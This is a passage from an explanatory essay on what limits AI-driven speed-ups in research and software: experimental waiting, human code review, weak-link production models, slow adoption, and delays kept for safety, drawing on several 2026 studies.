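Data can be missing because nobody has collected it or because the events haven't happened yet. Reasoning alone can't show how a new material will look after 20 years in seawater if nobody can reliably simulate the corrosion. In complex systems, even good data may not help much. Tiny errors in measuring today's weather grow until they spoil the forecast, so a forecaster a thousand times as intelligent might predict only a few days further ahead.

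Human laws, schedules and habits cause delays even when everyone is in a hurry. In 2020, a US Food and Drug Administration committee met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that one reason may have been a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance.

Amodei still expects powerful AI to speed up biology about tenfold, giving 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. By Amdahl's law, that is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up at most 10% of the time biological research takes now. For the forecast to be right, either biologists must wait less than most people think or AI must be able to remove much of the waiting.

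Laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on knowledge that people rarely write down. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. After eight weeks, 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without had completed the main sequence of procedures, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, and so few people finished that it could have missed a modest benefit. It also tested novices, so it provides little evidence about how much AI helps trained scientists.

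### Code that waits for reviewers

People can hold up the work even in software, which is nearly self-contained. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it.

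He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. The average developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. After removing changes that affected the whole company, the main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Some other methods gave smaller and less certain effects.

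The company was an unusually favourable place for AI because it had many recent projects and no limits on spending for AI tools. The gains came mainly in codebases started since 2022, where adopting AI raised output by about 44%. In older codebases, the estimated increase was 12%, which could have been due to chance.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped by changing who did the reviewing:

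| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures show how little the supply of careful human review grew. The number of pull requests that received a written comment from a person rose by a factor of

3.1 × 21 ÷ 39 ≈ 1.7

which is only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. If the company had insisted on a written comment for as large a share of changes as before, and its reviewers had done no more than they actually did, its output could have grown only 1.7-fold.

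It is unclear whether the company lost anything by this. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes didn't lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. But both measures miss defects that take longer to appear, and code that nobody understands may be hard to change later. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than the same developer's other pull requests of similar size in the same month.

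*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute among programmers over human code review. Some think it keeps AI from delivering its promised gains, and the company StrongDM instructs its agents that humans must not review the code. Others want people to remain accountable at every step. If the first group is right, much of the time software work spends waiting is due to a habit that companies can drop, but if the second is right, dropping it only makes the work look faster by leaving out part of the job.

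A company can also move people to where the work piles up. Suppose eight of a team's ten programmers write code and two review it, and AI makes the writing ten times faster. If the two reviewers were already fully busy, the team finishes no more than before. If five of the writers switch to reviewing, it finishes about 3.5 times as much. But experienced reviewers take years to train, so this works only if the writers who switch can already judge code well.

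### From code to finished software

Review is only one of several steps between writing code and having a product that people use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of AI's effect remains at each step. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people who were already using AI privately.

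The first generation of tools completes lines of code as the programmer types, the second consists of agents that work alongside the programmer, and the third consists of agents that work alone until a task is finished. With all three, developers made 180% more commits (saved bundles of related changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions for people to use). The release figure leaves out any contribution from the third generation, because those agents couldn't publish releases themselves.

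Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen sharply in some of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users need time to find the good ones. If users need time, programmers who work faster still have to wait for people to find their apps.

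The study covers mainly public projects, not companies' internal software, and follows developers for only about 30 weeks after they adopt a tool. The effect on releases was still growing during that time, as one would expect if finished products take months, so the long-run gain may be larger than 30%.

### When the slowest task sets the pace

Demirer and colleagues interpret their results with "weak-link" models, which economists use for work whose parts depend on one another. Michael Kremer published an early version in 1993, and Charles Jones, Philippe Aghion and others later applied the idea to AI. If the tasks that machines do and the tasks that people do are complements, more of one is of little use without more of the other, so even completely automating some tasks raises output by only a limited amount.

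The formula is the CES function used earlier for labour and compute. Demirer and colleagues treat each stage of software production as a combination of what arrives from the stage before, U, and human effort at the stage itself, H, both measured relative to their old levels. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means ρ = −3, and a weight of about three quarters on U:

output of a stage = [0.75 × U^(−3) + 0.25 × H^(−3)]^(−1/3)

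If human effort stays at 1 and the supply of code becomes unlimited, U^(−3) falls to zero and output rises to 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. The next stage can therefore gain at most 59%, and the gain shrinks further at each later stage up to the release. The last column of the table shows the results of this calculation.

| Stage | Line completion, measured gain | Agents working alongside, measured gain | Unlimited code, gain by the formula |
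|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | Unlimited |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 59% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 9% |

By this formula, a tool that wrote unlimited code instantly but did nothing else would raise releases by only 9%, about as much as simple line completion did. If people at the last stage also became twice as productive, releases would rise by more than 20%.

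The gains from agents, shown in the third column, exceeded the formula's ceiling for unlimited code at every stage after the first. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents also helping with later stages, such as by preparing whole pull requests, and conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages as tools improve. They call their formula highly stylised and fitted it only to the results for line completion, so the exact ceilings are not very reliable.

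*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a much more optimistic result for research as a whole because it assumes that thinking can replace physical work more easily. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Cobb–Douglas function, with a weight of 0.7 for thinking and 0.3 for physical labour and equipment, and set λ at 0.75 to allow for duplicated work. Thinking would have to increase 80-fold to raise the pace of research tenfold at first, compared with 22-fold if research needed no physical inputs. Since they expect AI's research effort to grow by a factor of at least ten million in a decade, needing about four times as much thinking makes little difference.

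With the same weights but the elasticity from software, unlimited thinking would raise the combined input to research only 1.5-fold, and the pace of research by about a third. The prediction of a century's progress in a decade therefore depends heavily on how well thinking can substitute for physical work.

The software estimate describes people's first months with a new tool, before most of their organisation had changed. It is a reasonable guide to the next year or two. Over a decade, firms can buy equipment, retrain staff and choose different methods, so thinking should replace other inputs more easily than the estimate implies, though perhaps not as easily as in the Cobb–Douglas function.

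MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that the slowest field need not hold back all the others. Overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-based fields could supply a century's worth even if medicine made none. But the average can mislead, because a sector that becomes much more productive often shrinks as a share of the economy. Farming did so in the United States, where it now supplies less than 1% of output. Slower sectors then make up a larger share, so their pace matters more to the total.

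### Limits on adoption

An invention affects the wider world only when people use it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their view of AI on this point. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society. They argue that many of the limits on this process lie outside the AI systems and would remain even if AI learned to improve itself.

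In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan describes limits at each stage, from inventing a method, to building products, to early use, to reorganising whole industries. When factories electrified, for example, owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work.

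The slides also report that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, which raised labour productivity by an estimated 0.125% to 0.875%. These figures imply that AI saved a quarter of the time in the hours when people used it. Even if it had done all the work in those hours instantly, productivity would have risen by less than 4%. At that level of use, faster models would add little, and larger gains would have to come from using AI for more of the work.

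Use has spread quickly since then, but unevenly. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems and judge that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. In some countries more than half the population uses it, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. Programmers are far ahead of most other workers. He and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which over 70% of developers said they use AI every day.

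Their own case shows how fast an eager organisation can move. AI wrote almost none of the company's pull requests before the target and about 90% of them by April 2026. But productivity took until the tenth month to nearly double, and developers gained more as they used the tools more. He and colleagues compare this with office computers, which raised productivity only after firms had reorganised work and trained their staff. The company's delay lasted months rather than decades, but a software company with an unlimited budget for AI faces fewer obstacles than a hospital or a court.

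### Does AI have to learn on the job?

Slow adoption could also slow the improvement of AI, if AI has to learn from real use. Cotra asked Narayanan about this in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, where they discuss products such as an agent that books travel. Narayanan expects such an agent to learn to handle unusual cases mostly by doing real tasks inside organisations. Developers have to wait for those cases to turn up, and customers may not want to be test subjects while the agent still makes mistakes.

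The consequences of mistakes matter separately from the amount of data. An error in a report wastes some of the reader's time, but an agent that buys the wrong ticket costs the user money. Narayanan thinks this helps explain why AI research assistants became useful before shopping agents did.

Cotra doubts that AI would need so much practice at each job. Companies might train models on games, programs and simulated settings, where data is easy to produce, and the skills might carry over. In her illustration, ten million attempts at video games might cut the real-world examples needed to learn a lawyer's job from ten million to 10,000. She suspects that AI lacks only one or two general abilities, such as noticing its own errors and learning from few examples. Once it has those, it might become reliable at many jobs at once.

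If each real example takes an hour to collect and a company can collect from 1,000 workplaces at a time, collecting ten million examples takes more than a year of continuous work, while collecting 10,000 takes ten hours. People who disagree about how well skills transfer therefore also disagree about whether this part of the waiting share is large or close to zero.

Narayanan said he would change his mind if a company developed a real-world skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, almost entirely in the laboratory, or if a general assistant worked well enough by 2026 for people to let it send emails and book flights. He would also count it as strong evidence if AI companies gave their own systems broad authority, for example to lead teams and spend large sums.

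AI companies have since moved some way towards meeting that last condition. Claude reportedly leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, a large change from 2025. But people still supervise the work, and AI research is unusually easy to do on a computer, so this doesn't show that the same models could run a hospital ward after training only in simulations.

Cotra and Narayanan also disagree about which delays matter. Narayanan expects effects on the wider world to build up over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies. Cotra replies that the least cautious users determine when AI's first drastic effects appear, even though the most cautious determine when it takes over the last job. A criminal doesn't wait for a regulator's approval, and an AI company can use a new model for its own research the day it finishes training. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts therefore doesn't guarantee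 that everything else will be slow.

### How far waiting can shrink

Even where each experiment takes a fixed time, better thinking can reduce the number of experiments. Suppose a company is looking for an effective drug, every trial takes two years, and each candidate has a 10% chance of success. Testing one candidate at a time takes 20 years on average. The company could choose its candidates better, run several trials at once, or do both:

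| Approach | Average time to first success | Average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, 10% chance each | 20 years | 10 |
| One at a time, 20% chance each | 10 years | 5 |
| Five at a time, 10% chance each | 4.9 years | 12 |
| Five at a time, 20% chance each | 3.0 years | 7 |

The search gets almost seven times faster, even though patients don't respond any sooner. A calculation that counted all 20 years as unavoidable waiting would have predicted no gain. The search still can't take less than two years, and running five trials at once takes five times as many patients and doctors at any one time. The company also loses the chance to learn from one trial before designing the next.

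MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this kind of saving to be large. They argue that if experiments are the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. AI could also reanalyse existing data. Both would cost much less than building new laboratories, so they would probably come first.

Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, far more than laboratories could have determined in the same time. But it learned from structures that laboratories had worked out over decades, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that it leaves out details that matter for drugs and that experiments still reveal. Simulation saves the most time in fields where people have already done a lot of slow measurement.

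Robots and automated laboratories could reduce the time spent handling samples. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a robot can work about five times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. Suppose an experiment takes ten days, five for a technician to handle samples and five for cells to grow. A robot that worked at the technician's pace, but around the clock, would cut the handling to one day and the experiment to six, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Growing the cells would then take five sixths of the time.

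General-purpose robots were not ready to do the physical work of experiments in early 2025, when MacAskill and Moorhouse compared their dexterity to that of an extremely drunk person. They expect better AI to improve the robots' control and mass production to lower their price, but people would have to build the first large generation. Time spent waiting on physical work is therefore likely to shrink later than the waiting that can be reduced by choosing and designing experiments better.

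### Delays people may want to keep

Some waiting protects people, and they may refuse to give it up. A two-year drug trial can reveal side effects in the second year that a shorter trial would miss. Volunteers also need time to decide whether to take part, and residents need time to discuss whether they want a power plant next to their town. An AI adviser could explain the choices more quickly, but they would still have to understand them.

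MacAskill and Moorhouse use the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 to show what happens when events speed up but people don't. At ten times the pace, the crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, later wrote that the group would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours. For people in general, a tenfold acceleration of technology would be like being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day while technology advanced at its usual speed.

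Stronger AI may even add new delays, such as Anthropic's reported 14-day wait before using a new model for further development. Such a wait lengthens a six-month development cycle by about 8%, but it would double a two-week cycle. As development gets faster, a company that keeps a fixed safety check therefore falls further behind one that doesn't.
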